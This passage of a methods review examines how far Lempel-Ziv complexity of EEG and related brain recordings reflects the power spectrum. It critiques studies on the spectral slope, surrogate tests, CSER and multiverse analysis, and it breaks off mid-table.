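In *Complexity and 1/f slope jointly reflect brain states*, Medel, Irani and colleagues (2023) simulated 256 signals with slopes from 0 to 2. Each lasted 5 seconds and had 1,000 samples per second. To make each signal, they set the amplitude at each frequency according to the slope, chose the phases at random and converted the result into a time series. They then computed LZ with a median threshold.

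LZ fell steadily as the slope steepened. By trial and error, Medel and colleagues found a curve that fitted the results with an R² above 0.99, which means that it accounted for more than 99% of the variance in LZ:

LZ = a · exp(−b · ln²(sᶜ + 1))

Here a, b and c are adjustable constants. The relation was essentially the same in windows of 2 to 20 seconds. It also kept its general form when the phases were not evenly spread, although LZ began to fall once nearly all the waves started at the same phase.

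The high R² is not very surprising, because the signals differed only in slope and random phases, so any statistic computed from them had to depend on the slope. The simulation shows that the relation is monotonic and that 5 seconds of signal are enough to keep random error small, but it can't show whether the brain produces signals of this kind.

Medel and colleagues also simulated a network of spiking neurons, with four excitatory cells for every inhibitory one. They multiplied the strength of inhibition by 21 factors from ¼ to 4 and estimated the field potential that the network would produce. Stronger inhibition steepened the slope and lowered LZ, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.96 in size. (The paper prints it as a positive number, although the relation is inverse.)

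This is somewhat better evidence, because the slope resulted from the simulated neurons' activity and the researchers did not set it directly. But the researchers varied only the strength of inhibition, and any two measures that steadily rise or fall with inhibition would have a rank correlation close to 1 or −1, even if they reflected different properties of the signal.

### A much looser relation in animals

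Medel and colleagues then analyzed public recordings from two macaques and two rats, awake and under propofol, which strengthens inhibition. Each monkey had 128 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere, and each rat had 16 on the membrane that covers the brain. As in the network, the slope was steeper and LZ lower under propofol. The reported effect size (the share of variance explained by the difference between states) was 0.467 for the slope but only 0.063 for LZ.

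The researchers then asked whether the electrodes with the largest change in slope also had the largest change in LZ. Across all 288 electrodes, the change in slope explained 20% of the variance in the change in LZ (a correlation of about −0.45). A model with a separate relation for each animal explained 23%. The relation was significant in both monkeys and one rat but not in the other rat (p = 0.36).

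The result from that rat is weak evidence that the relation was absent, because it is based on only 16 electrodes. The significant results should also be interpreted cautiously, because neighbouring electrodes record overlapping signals and so do not provide independent observations.

Medel and colleagues describe the relation as a "one-to-one mapping in both synthetic and empirical data". The simulations support that description, but the recordings do not. If the slope determined LZ exactly, it would explain almost all of the variance in LZ, but in the recordings it explained only about 20%.

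### What the gap could mean

The full spectrum may account for some or all of the unexplained 80%. Medel and colleagues fitted the slope only between 30 and 80 Hz, a range that earlier models had linked to inhibition, but they computed LZ on the whole signal, where much slower waves usually determine most of the median crossings.

For the noise in the table with a slope of 2 and a flat spectrum below 1 Hz, the upper limit on the entropy rate is 0.18 bits per digit. If the spectrum is flat below 10 Hz instead, the limit rises to 0.43, even though the slope between 30 and 80 Hz is still exactly 2. Two electrodes could therefore have the same fitted slope but very different LZ values solely because their spectra flatten at different frequencies. In simulations by Medel and colleagues, raising the frequency at which the slope began also raised LZ, most of all for steep slopes.

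The best frequency range for fitting the slope may also differ between states. Alnes, Bächlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural complexity and the spectral slope characterise auditory processing in wakefulness and sleep*, found that complexity correlated strongly with the slope at 2–20 Hz during sleep, but with the slope at 20–40 Hz during wakefulness. Comparing wakefulness with anaesthesia using a single range may therefore miss part of the relation between complexity and slope in one state.

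Rhythms are another possible cause. Medel and colleagues removed rhythmic peaks from the spectrum before fitting the slope, but computed LZ on signals that still contained the rhythms. If propofol changed a rhythm more at some electrodes than at others, LZ could change without a matching change in slope. This effect would appear in the full spectrum but not in the slope.

Random error also weakens the relation. Suppose the researchers measured the change in slope and the change in LZ twice each, and the two measurements of each correlated at 0.6. Even if the true changes were perfectly correlated, one measured change would explain only 36% of the variance in the other. A relation that is strong over a wide range of values can also look weak over a narrow one. The simulated slopes ran from 0 to 2, but the changes probably varied much less between electrodes, because propofol affects the signals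 at all the electrodes in one brain at the same time.

Finally, some of the gap could come from structure that the spectrum misses, such as bursts or phase alignment. The analysis cannot separate this from the other causes. It shows that the 30–80 Hz slope cannot replace LZ at individual electrodes, but it does not show whether the whole spectrum could.

Höhn and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed more clearly in awake people. Mental tasks flattened the slope at 30–45 Hz but lowered LZ in the same range.

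### Lag-1 autocorrelation as a substitute

Montoya and colleagues compared LZ with the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is simpler to compute and needs no threshold. Besides the Markov chain, they used random Cantor sets, which they made by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping each half with a fixed probability. They also averaged one of these sequences over longer and longer windows, which gradually removed its correlation. In every case, LZ was lower when the autocorrelation was higher.

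Montoya and colleagues then analysed two sets of EEG recordings. The first came from 51 people who saw pictures of happy faces in 32 trials each. They computed both measures for the 100 milliseconds before each picture and for the last 200 milliseconds of the trial. Trials with higher autocorrelation had lower LZ, and the relation was roughly linear both within individuals and in the pooled data.

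The second analysis used 53 channels of resting EEG. Closing the eyes raised the autocorrelation and lowered LZ, so the values formed two separate clusters. The two measures also varied together over time in 75-second windows. The abstract mentions a relation across subjects, but the resting analysis describes only one person. Two clusters can also create a strong overall relation even if the measures are barely related within each cluster.

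The filter is a bigger problem. Montoya and colleagues kept only 8–13 Hz before applying a median threshold. A wave in this range crosses its median 16 to 26 times a second, so a 100-millisecond window contains about two crossings. The binary string is then a few long runs of zeros and ones, and its LZ depends mainly on the number and length of these runs.

The lag-1 autocorrelation of a steady wave also depends only on its frequency and the sampling rate. In the first dataset, which was sampled 2,000 times per second, it is 0.9997 for an 8 Hz wave and 0.9992 for a 13 Hz wave. Both measures therefore largely reflected the frequency of the alpha rhythm, so a close relation between them was likely from the start.

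The filter also removed the slow waves and most of the fast activity that distinguish waking from deep sleep or anaesthesia, and neither dataset included a loss of consciousness. Montoya and colleagues conclude that autocorrelation may explain a large proportion of the variability in LZ, but they give no correlation coefficients for the EEG, so it is unclear how large.

They acknowledge that the two measures are not mathematically equivalent, because a single coefficient leaves out more complicated dependencies. For example, a string that switches between 0 and 1 exactly every 20 digits has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, the same as the earlier Markov chain at 250 Hz, but its entropy rate is zero instead of 0.29 bits per digit. The full autocorrelation function would distinguish the two strings.

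Other single values taken from the autocorrelation function have similar limits. Medel and colleagues measured how long the autocorrelation of their simulated signals took to fall by half. This time was closely related to LZ when the slope began at 0.1 Hz, but the relation mostly disappeared when the slope began above 2 Hz, which is more realistic for brain recordings.

Montoya and colleagues also prefer autocorrelation because they consider it easier to link to physiology, such as stronger rhythms or greater synchrony between neurons. That advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because a higher lag-1 autocorrelation could come from slower waves, a stronger alpha rhythm or less muscle noise, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone. It is easier to accept their more modest recommendation that researchers who report a change in LZ also report the autocorrelation, so that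 readers can see whether the simpler measure changed too.

### Many measures, one slope

Donoghue and colleagues extended the comparison to many measures, including LZ, sample entropy, permutation entropy and several fractal dimensions. They simulated 1,000 signals of 30 seconds each, with slopes from 0 to 2.5. About 30% were pure noise, and the rest also contained a rhythm between 5 and 35 Hz.

The rank correlations between the measures had absolute values of 0.97 to 1.00 in pure noise, but only 0.31 to 0.95 in signals with a rhythm. The measures therefore differed mainly in how they responded to rhythms. Adding a rhythm changed LZ and sample entropy little, but it changed permutation entropy noticeably. It is therefore risky to assume that a result for one measure applies to another, even if the two are almost perfectly correlated in noise.

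The researchers also found mostly strong correlations between the measures in two EEG datasets. In the larger one, with 111 people aged 6 to 44, older participants had flatter spectra (a correlation of −0.52 between slope and age). Once the researchers controlled for the slope, every other measure was significantly less correlated with age, except the time the autocorrelation takes to fall by half.

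These results suggest that separate studies of entropy, complexity and spectral slope have often described the same differences between people. But a smaller correlation can still reflect a relationship, and shared variance does not show which measure is more fundamental. All the participants were awake with their eyes closed, so the data do not show whether the measures would overlap as much when comparing waking with unconsciousness.

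*Changes in EEG multiscale entropy and power‐law frequency scaling* reports a similar overlap in sleep. In that study, entropy at short time scales and the spectral slope largely captured the same phenomenon across the sleep cycle, and nonlinear properties of the signal accounted for a smaller portion of the changes in entropy.

### Slow oscillations and silent neurons

González and colleagues asked which frequencies account for the drop in complexity during sleep. They recorded from the motor, somatosensory and visual cortex of 12 freely moving rats and split each signal at 12 Hz. They measured complexity with a variant of permutation entropy rather than LZ. This variant depends only on how often the most common rank-order pattern of five samples occurs.

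Below 12 Hz, complexity was high in waking and REM sleep and much lower in non-REM sleep, as is usually found. Any boundary between 8 and 20 Hz still distinguished the states. Above 12 Hz, complexity was as low in REM sleep as in non-REM sleep. González and colleagues attribute this to muscle activity, which disappears in REM sleep and followed the same pattern as high-frequency complexity.

Slow activity was thus enough to reproduce the pattern, but faster brain activity may still matter. The high-frequency analysis used patterns of successive samples at 1,024 Hz, so it mainly reflected activity above about 200 Hz. The researchers acknowledge that it could have missed information between 12 and 200 Hz, which includes the beta band and most of the gamma band.

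For the low-frequency analysis, González and colleagues chose lags of 25 samples in waking, 21 in REM sleep and 17 in non-REM sleep. Complexity rose with the lag in every state, so the longer lag would have raised the waking value even if the signals had been identical. Comparing the states at one fixed lag would give a fairer estimate of the difference.

The same drop during non-REM sleep appeared in field potentials from 11 other rats, and in artificial field potentials that González and colleagues built from the spikes of individual neurons. The drop is therefore unlikely to come only from muscle activity or the spread of current through the head.

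González, Cavelli and colleagues propose in *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* that DOWN states make the activity of the whole neuronal population more repetitive and predictable in slow-wave sleep than in waking or REM sleep. DOWN states are periods, recurring throughout slow-wave sleep, when large groups of neurons fall silent together.

DOWN states also produce the slow waves in the EEG, so they may cause both the steeper spectrum and the lower complexity of deep sleep. If they do, statistically removing the effect of the slope from LZ would also remove part of a real change in how neurons behave.

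## Tests for what complexity adds to the spectrum

Medel and colleagues compared LZ with the slope of the spectrum, and Montoya and colleagues compared it with the lag-1 autocorrelation. Each of these measures summarises only part of the spectrum. Surrogate copies with the same power spectrum as the recording allow a comparison with the whole spectrum. Shuffled copies can't be used for this because shuffling the digits also destroys the spectrum.

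### Phase randomisation

The Fourier transform rewrites a segment as a sum of waves. Ten seconds at 250 Hz give about 1,250 of them, spaced 0.1 Hz apart. Each wave has an amplitude, which determines the power at its frequency, and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. Phase randomisation then works as follows:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the segment.
2. Keep every amplitude, but replace every phase with a random angle.
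3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into a new series of voltages.
4. Binarize this series by the same rule as the original and compute LZ.

Because each copy is random, researchers usually make many and average their scores.

Randomizing the phases of a recording can greatly change its Lempel-Ziv phrase count. For example, suppose a recording is flat except for one sharp spike in the middle. The spike contains all frequencies equally, with their phases aligned so that they cancel everywhere else. With random phases they no longer cancel, and the copy is white noise. If the threshold is the mean, the original becomes a string of 2,500 digits with a single 1. The 1976 rule finds three phrases in that string and more than 200 in the copy.

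The test divides the real LZ by the average LZ of the copies. A ratio close to 1 means the spectrum is enough to account for the score, although binarization may hide other structure in the signal. A ratio far from 1 means the segment is not a typical sample of stationary Gaussian noise with that spectrum. In *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) describe the test as a comparison with a linear model that has the same autocorrelation.

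A ratio far from 1 does not prove that the brain's dynamics are nonlinear, because a signal that changes partway through the segment can also produce one. Suppose a segment consists of 9.5 seconds of faint white noise and half a second of a very large slow wave. The slow wave dominates the spectrum, so the copies are slow throughout and score low. The original scores high because its digits are mostly random, which puts the ratio well above 1. The Fourier transform also treats the segment as a loop, so a jump between the last voltage and the first adds false high-frequency power to the copies.

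Phase randomisation also makes the voltages approximately Gaussian, even if the originals were not. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates correct for this. Researchers first replace the original voltages with Gaussian values in the same rank order, then randomise the phases. Finally, they rearrange the original voltages to follow the rank order of the randomised series. The copy has exactly the recording's voltages, but its spectrum matches only approximately. An iterative version improves the match.

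With a median threshold, the final step does not affect LZ, because it changes the voltages but not their ranks, so the same samples stay above the median. The first step can still matter, since it changes the spectrum that the copies inherit. An amplitude-adjusted test can therefore rule out a simple distortion of the voltages, such as an amplifier compressing large values, but not a change partway through the segment.

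### Separate or shared phases across channels

When a recording has several channels, researchers must also choose whether to draw one random angle per frequency and add it to all channels, or draw a separate angle for each channel. Two channels are correlated at a given frequency if their waves keep a consistent phase difference. Adding the same angle to both waves leaves that difference unchanged and so preserves the correlation, while adding separate angles makes the difference random and destroys the correlation.

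Schartner and colleagues made phase-randomised copies of the signals using separate shifts, then divided LZc by its value for those copies. This did not greatly change the contrast between waking and propofol anaesthesia, which they took as evidence that LZc captures more than changes in the spectrum.

That is true of the spectra of individual channels, but the result does not establish nonlinear structure. The table shows the expected scores for two channels of Gaussian white noise, binarized at the mean. The channels have the same flat spectrum in both rows, and only the correlation between them differs.

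| Correlation between channels | Score of the recording | Ratio with separate shifts | Ratio with shared shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

With separate shifts, the ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.80 even though the example is entirely linear. The same could have happened in the propofol recordings, where unconsciousness made most volunteers' channels more alike. Repeating the test with shared shifts would show how much of the contrast remains.

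As a further argument, Schartner and colleagues noted that the change in delta power did not correlate significantly with the change in LZc across volunteers. But with seven people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, and delta is only one part of the spectrum.

They also pointed out that LZc could distinguish waking from mild sedation to some extent, whereas delta power could not. But the theta and beta bands did better than LZc. Under mild sedation, the share of power in the theta band fell and the share in the beta band rose, both with a large effect in all seven people. LZc showed a large effect in four.

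Single-channel LZ avoids the problem because it has no correlations between channels to destroy. *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness, Destabilize NREM Sleep* used phase-randomised copies in this way for frontal and occipital channels. Brito and colleagues did the same in rats and found that LZ was still lower under ketamine after they divided it by the surrogate score. Their result is better evidence of structure that the spectrum doesn't capture, although bursts or other changes within a segment could still have produced it.

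### Splitting a difference between two states

Comparing each state with its own surrogates can also falsely indicate that two states differ in more than their spectra, as Mediano and colleagues showed in a 2020 paper. They combined two different spectra with identical phases, so that the signals in each pair differed only in their spectra. They subtracted the average LZ of each signal's surrogates from the signal's own LZ and tested whether the corrected scores differed. The test was often positive.

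Suppose the phases are so well aligned that both signals score 0.1, while their surrogates score 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting the surrogate scores gives corrected scores of −0.7 and −0.4, a difference of 0.3 that comes entirely from the spectra. Dividing by the surrogate scores would not solve the problem in this example, because the ratios, 0.125 and 0.2, would still differ.

Mediano and colleagues instead swap phases between real segments. They first combine each segment's amplitudes with the phases of another segment from the same state, which breaks any link between a segment's amplitudes and its own phases. They then do the same with phases from the other state. The table gives invented average LZ values for the four combinations.

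| | Phases from waking | Phases from sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes from waking | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Amplitudes from sleep | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The spectral part is the difference between the row averages, 0.61 − 0.45 = 0.16. The phase part is the difference between the column averages, 0.54 − 0.52 = 0.02. If the untouched recordings score 0.60 in waking and 0.40 in sleep, the total difference is 0.20. The remaining 0.02 is the interaction, which depends on the original pairing of amplitudes and phases. The three parts always add up to the total, and calculating the phase part before the spectral part gives the same result.

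Mediano and colleagues applied the method to MEG from 131 people who rested and performed a task in which they sometimes had to withhold a response. They used 100 windows of about 4 seconds per person, a mean threshold, the 1976 algorithm and 500 random swaps. During the task, LZ fell at the front of the head and rose elsewhere. Spectral changes accounted for about 7.5 of the 8 units of difference, or 94%.

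They also report that the phase and interaction parts went in the opposite direction to the overall change. This does not quite fit with a spectral share of 94%, because if the other parts opposed the total, the spectral part would have to be larger than the total. The 94% is probably a rough figure for the whole map of sensors. Participants were awake in both conditions, so the spectral share could be different for sleep or anaesthesia.

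### Awake children with slow waves

Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that causes severe developmental delay, have large delta waves even when they are awake and responsive. Their EEGs can therefore test whether an index responds to consciousness or just to slow waves. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness across diverse regimes* (Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) compared waking with non-REM sleep in 34 of these children. It also studied 37 children with typical development and 11 with Dup15q syndrome, who have extra copies of the stretch of chromosome 15 that many children with Angelman syndrome lack. Children with Dup15q have strong beta activity that can persist into sleep.

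The researchers trained classifiers on the Angelman recordings and tested them on the other two groups. One classifier used single-channel entropy measures, including LZ, permutation entropy and multiscale entropy. Others used absolute or relative power in six frequency bands from 0.5 to 32 Hz. The table gives the area under the ROC curve after principal component analysis combined the measures of each type.

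| Group | Entropy measures | Absolute power | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelman (training data) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Typical development | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Dup15q | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Entropy had the larger area in all 18 comparisons, which included measures of connectivity between channels, and the difference was significant in 12. When Frohlich and colleagues trained the classifiers on typically developing children instead, entropy's advantage was somewhat weaker but remained significant in every comparison involving Angelman syndrome.

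Six individual measures, none of them LZ, reached an area of at least 0.90 in all three groups. Four were versions of permutation entropy, and two measured shared patterns between distant channels. The spectrum did change with sleep in children with Angelman syndrome. Their share of power at 1–2 Hz was 1.10 standard deviations higher in sleep than in waking, a larger change than the drop of 0.42 standard deviations in LZ.

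The comparison also does not show that entropy contains information missing from the spectrum. Averaging power over six bands discards detail, and the classifiers could combine the bands only in a simple weighted sum. Permutation entropy might do better because it summarises the same spectrum more usefully. Frohlich and colleagues mention an earlier Angelman study in which a multiscale version of LZ separated waking from sleep best at delta time scales. Either more irregular slow waves in waking or a shift of power within the delta band could explain that result.

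They addressed this by applying the method of swapping amplitudes and phases to permutation entropy in the Angelman recordings. They added the phase and interaction parts and compared the sum with the amplitude part at five lags. The sum was significantly larger at lags of 8 milliseconds (d = 0.60) and 64 milliseconds (d = 0.58), which correspond to activity at about 16–40 Hz and 2–5 Hz. They did not report what percentage of the change each part explained.

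Frohlich and colleagues conclude that changes in entropy with conscious state are independent of changes in the spectrum. Their result supports the narrower claim that the spectrum does not explain all of the change in permutation entropy at two of the five lags. The result at 64 milliseconds is the more convincing of the two, because the other result covers a faster range, where muscle activity could contribute even after artefact removal. Neither this study nor the MEG study measured how much of the drop in LZ from waking to unconsciousness changes in the spectrum explain.

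The evidence these children provide about consciousness is also limited. Frohlich and colleagues treated non-REM sleep as unconscious, although people sometimes dream in it, and they could not reliably identify its stages in Angelman syndrome. Behavioural tests showed that the children were responsive when awake, but these tests took place outside the EEG recordings. Still, the waking children were almost certainly conscious, so strong delta waves alone are not a reliable sign of unconsciousness. Frohlich and colleagues list other cases of large delta waves in awake people, including people with Rett syndrome and people given drugs such as atropine and baclofen.

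### Entropy rate from a linear model

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity*, take a different approach. Their measure, Complexity via State-space Entropy Rate (CSER), estimates the entropy rate of the voltages directly, without binarization. It uses a state-space model, which treats the recording as a noisy view of a hidden state that changes over time:

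next state = A × current state + noise

voltage = C × current state + noise

A and C are tables of constants that a program fits to the data. The fitted model predicts each voltage from all the earlier ones, and the variance of its errors shows how unpredictable the signal is. If the errors are Gaussian and the signal has been scaled to a variance of 1, the entropy rate in bits per sample is

CSER = ½ log₂(2πe σ²)

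where σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. White noise has σ² = 1 and a CSER of 2.05 bits. If only 1% of the variance is unpredictable, CSER is −1.27 bits. Negative values are possible because voltages are continuous, and they still mean that the signal is more predictable.

Mediano and colleagues compared CSER with LZ in three datasets: MEG from 15 people on LSD or placebo, EEG from 9 people awake and in dreamless non-REM sleep, and recordings from the brain surface of 4 monkeys awake and anaesthetised with ketamine and medetomidine. Both measures rose with LSD (p < 0.001) and fell in sleep (p < 0.001) and anaesthesia (p < 0.05).

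In simulations, CSER came close to the true entropy rate within about 1,000 samples, while LZ needed far more data when a signal had a long memory. The comparison somewhat favours CSER, because its test signals came from linear models of the kind it assumes. The test signals for LZ were generated by random logical rules instead.

### Why gamma carried the difference

CSER can be split exactly by frequency. By the previous section's formula for the unpredictable share of variance, the logarithm of σ² is the average of the logarithm of the power over all frequencies, so each band contributes the part of that average that falls within it. Gamma, which Mediano and colleagues defined as everything above 25 Hz, contributed most to the difference between states in all three datasets. Under LSD, CSER rose in gamma but fell slightly in every other band. They interpreted the results as support for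 theories that link high-frequency activity to consciousness.

The scaling and the width of the bands make this interpretation doubtful. The recordings had a sampling rate of 200 Hz, so gamma covered 75 of the 100 Hz in the spectrum and delta covered 3. Suppose half of a waking signal's variance lies below 4 Hz, and in sleep the power below 4 Hz triples while nothing else changes. The total variance then doubles, and scaling it back to 1 halves the power at every frequency above 4 Hz.

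| Frequencies | Actual change in power | Change in contribution to CSER (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 Hz | Tripled | +0.012 |
| 4–25 Hz | None | −0.105 |
| 25–100 Hz | None | −0.375 |
| Total | | −0.468 |

Gamma accounts for 80% of the drop in CSER, although only the slow waves changed. A large gamma contribution therefore does not show that gamma activity changed.

Two eLife reviewers of *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity* questioned its gamma result. One noted that gamma might not stand out if the researchers divided each band's contribution by its width. The other found the result hard to reconcile with the dominance of low-frequency changes in sleep, anaesthesia and the psychedelic state, and asked for ordinary power spectra alongside it. That reviewer also wanted a direct correlation between LZ and CSER, which looked nearly identical, and a comparison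 with sample and multiscale entropy. eLife judged the method potentially valuable but the evidence for its superiority incomplete. The eLife version is unrevised and includes no reply to the reviewers.

The reviewers also questioned the other advantage that Mediano and colleagues claim for CSER, its ability to track entropy from one sample to the next. One monkey heard a series of tones with occasional unexpected ones. The difference in entropy between expected and unexpected tones peaked about 20 milliseconds before the difference in the average brain response. One reviewer suspected that the entropy curve simply reflected the size of that response. This suspicion has some basis, because the method averages the prediction errors over trials before computing entropy, which with a linear model gives the same result as computing the errors of the average response. An alternative analysis with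 short sliding windows found no significant difference between the tones.

### If the spectrum explained everything

CSER depends only on the spectrum of the fitted model, so it cannot detect structure beyond the spectrum. Yet it changed in the same direction as LZ in all three datasets. An index can therefore be fully redundant with the spectrum and still distinguish states of consciousness.

If LZ were equally redundant, researchers could no longer count a drop in LZ and a steeper spectrum as two independent findings. They could not use LZ to favor a theory that links consciousness to diverse brain activity over a rival theory based on slow waves, because both theories would predict the same result. LZ would also probably fail in the same patients as the spectrum, although a well-chosen summary of the spectrum can outperform power in a single band.

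If the spectrum fully explained the drop in LZ, the loss of diversity would still be real, because a Gaussian signal with a steeper spectrum is more predictable and LZ would be measuring this correctly. Such a result also would not show that the spectrum causes unconsciousness, since periods of neuronal silence could change both the spectrum and LZ.

LZ can carry information beyond the spectrum without being a better marker of consciousness, because an artefact or an irrelevant burst can also move the ratio away from 1. Complexity can also vary independently of the level of consciousness, as Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity, Slow Oscillations, and Complexity*. The relevant test for a clinic is whether adding LZ to a classifier that already uses the full spectrum reduces its errors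 in new patients.

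## Running every reasonable pipeline on the same data

Most of the checks described so far changed one setting at a time. Schartner and colleagues, for example, repeated their propofol analysis with different segment lengths, then with different numbers of electrodes, and then band by band. Such checks can miss effects that depend on the combination of settings. A 2-second segment may work well at 500 Hz, where it contains 1,000 samples, but badly at 125 Hz, where it contains 250. Readers also can't usually tell whether a paper reports every setting the researchers tried.

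A multiverse analysis runs every defensible pipeline on the same data and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and tried it on a psychology study. The study had reported that women's religiosity changes with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In its first sample, of 275 women, the p-value was 0.012.

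Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for the choices behind this result, taking them from the same research group's other papers where they could. They listed five definitions of high- and low-fertility days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to decide who counted as single, three rules about irregular cycles and two about uncertain dates. Of the 180 possible combinations, Steegen and colleagues dropped 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by one measure of cycle length but dated their cycles by another. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below 0.05.

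### A design with 216 pipelines

A researcher could do the same with LZ in waking and anaesthesia. The design below uses settings from earlier sections and keeps the filter and artefact removal fixed.

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 125, 250 or 500 Hz |
| Reference | Linked mastoids, average or surface Laplacian |
| Symbols | Voltage above its median, voltage above its mean, Hilbert amplitude above its mean, or rank order of three samples |
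| Segment length | 2, 5 or 10 seconds |
| Normalisation | Formula based on string length, or shuffled copy |

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 pipelines. Changing one setting at a time from a default pipeline would test only 11 of them.

Shuffling a string of rank-order symbols creates sequences that no signal can produce, so even white noise would score only about 0.6 in the 27 pipelines that combine rank order with a shuffled copy. The researcher should shuffle the voltages before ranking them, or drop these pipelines.

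The pipelines give scores on different scales, so the researcher compares effect sizes rather than raw scores. For each pipeline, the effect size could be the average difference between waking and anaesthesia across people, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

Poldrack notes in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* that a scientific problem rarely has a single appropriate workflow, because methods often involve trade-offs. Choosing a segment length involves such a trade-off, since longer segments reduce bias but give the signal more time to drift.

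### Why these are not 216 confirmations

Many of the pipelines are nearly the same. With a median threshold, both normalisations give almost the same effect size. In clean, symmetrical data the mean is also close to the median. The 108 pipelines that apply a threshold to the voltage may therefore amount to only 27 distinct analyses, each counted four times.

Even pipelines that differ more use data from the same people, so if one volunteer happened to be drowsy during the waking recording, that would affect every result. Suppose the effect sizes from any two pipelines would correlate at 0.8 if researchers repeated the experiment many times. The average of n such estimates is then as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1) × 0.8] independent ones, so 216 pipelines are worth about 1.25 independent estimates. Running more pipelines shows how much the result depends on the settings, but researchers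 need to record more people to find out whether it holds in the population.

### Testing the whole curve

The number of significant results is hard to interpret because the pipelines are correlated. If there were no effect, about 6 of the 120 analyses by Steegen and colleagues would have a p-value below 0.05 on average, and 7 did. But the correlation affects how much that number varies between datasets. With 216 independent tests and no real effect, about 95% of datasets would give between 5 and 17 significant results. With strongly correlated tests, most datasets would give very few and some would give dozens.

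Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, address this by choosing a set of justified, valid and non-redundant analyses, plotting the results, and testing them jointly. The plot orders the effects from smallest to largest and marks the settings that produced each one, so readers can see whether one option accounts for all the small effects.

For the EEG design, the researcher could test the curve by shuffling the labels:

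1. Compute the average waking score and anaesthesia score of each person in every pipeline.
2. For each person, decide at random whether to swap the two labels, and use the same swaps in all 216 pipelines.
3. Recompute the 216 effect sizes and note their median.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled median is at least as large as the real one.

Using the same label swaps in every pipeline preserves the correlations between pipelines. The researcher has to swap the labels on all of a person's segments together, since segments from one person resemble each other. With seven volunteers, as in the propofol study, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/128, or about 0.008. Swapping labels does not change the LZ scores, so the researcher computes them only once.

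Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification curves to three published findings about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the effect of giving hurricanes female or male names. They judged one finding robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

Larger designs quickly become slow to compute. Adding a choice of four filters, three cleaning methods, three electrode sets and two LZ algorithms would raise the number of pipelines from 216 to 15,552. *Multicurious* (2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, allows running a sample of the plausible pipelines instead. A random sample of 500 would estimate the share of all pipelines that show a drop in LZ to within about 4 percentage points.

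### When some pipelines are worse than others

A multiverse analysis treats its options as equally reasonable. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) consider what happens if some of the choices are not arbitrary. One danger is that poor pipelines make a real effect look weaker than it is.

A sleep researcher might add a choice between two filters to the design, one that keeps 1–45 Hz and one that keeps 30–45 Hz. Höhn and colleagues found that LZ fell during sleep in the wide range but rose slightly in the narrow one. If the effect size for the drop were 1.2 with the wide filter and −0.1 (a slight rise) with the narrow one, the average over all 432 pipelines would be 0.55, which is far from the result with either filter. Adding a second narrow filter with the same result would lower the average to 0.33, even with the same recordings.

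Steegen and colleagues wanted a multiverse to identify the choices on which a conclusion depends, so the average is the wrong thing to look at. A plot that marks the filter used in each pipeline would show the split immediately. This answers the objection only partly, because deciding which half of the results to trust takes a separate argument, such as the earlier one about how a narrow filter restricts changes in amplitude.

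Researchers should justify excluding a pipeline before they see the results. Otherwise, they could influence the answer by choosing which pipelines to exclude. They can also test pipelines on simulated signals with known entropy rates and drop any pipeline that ranks the signals in the wrong order, without looking at the difference between waking and anaesthesia.

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions by whether there are principled reasons to consider the options equivalent or non-equivalent, or too little knowledge to tell. They recommend treating the multiverse as exploratory when there is too little knowledge. For LZ, mean and median thresholds are close to equivalent on clean voltages. Equal-width bins are clearly worse if the recording contains large artefacts. The choice of reference is harder to classify because researchers may not know whether local or widespread activity matters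 more for consciousness.

A multiverse can also make a false result look robust. All 216 pipelines above use the same filter and artefact removal. If muscle tone dropped under anaesthesia and some muscle noise remained in the waking data, most or all of the pipelines could show a drop in LZ, and shuffling the labels would confirm that the states differ. Varying the filter and the cleaning method would help reveal the problem only if at least one option removed the muscle noise.

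### Fourteen entropy measures on one psilocybin dataset

*Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* (McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this kind of analysis. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen at thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels, in this case about once every two seconds. Thirteen earlier fMRI studies had examined psychedelics and brain entropy, each using a different measure, and one of them had used two.

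McCulloch and colleagues computed all 14 measures on 121 scans of 28 healthy people, taken before psilocybin and several times after it. They tested whether each measure rose with the drug level in the blood, the estimated share of serotonin 2A receptors that the drug occupied, and the intensity of the experience on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction that the measures would rise came from the entropic brain hypothesis, which links the richness of the psychedelic state to higher entropy in brain signals.

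McCulloch and colleagues repeated the analysis with six variations on their main denoising pipeline, changing the frequency filter, the correction for head movement, the treatment of damaged images or the removal of the signal shared by the whole brain. They report consistent rises in five measures, inconsistent rises in one and no consistent effect in eight. The table shows how often each of the first six measures rose.

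| Measure | What it describes | Variations in which the rise remained |
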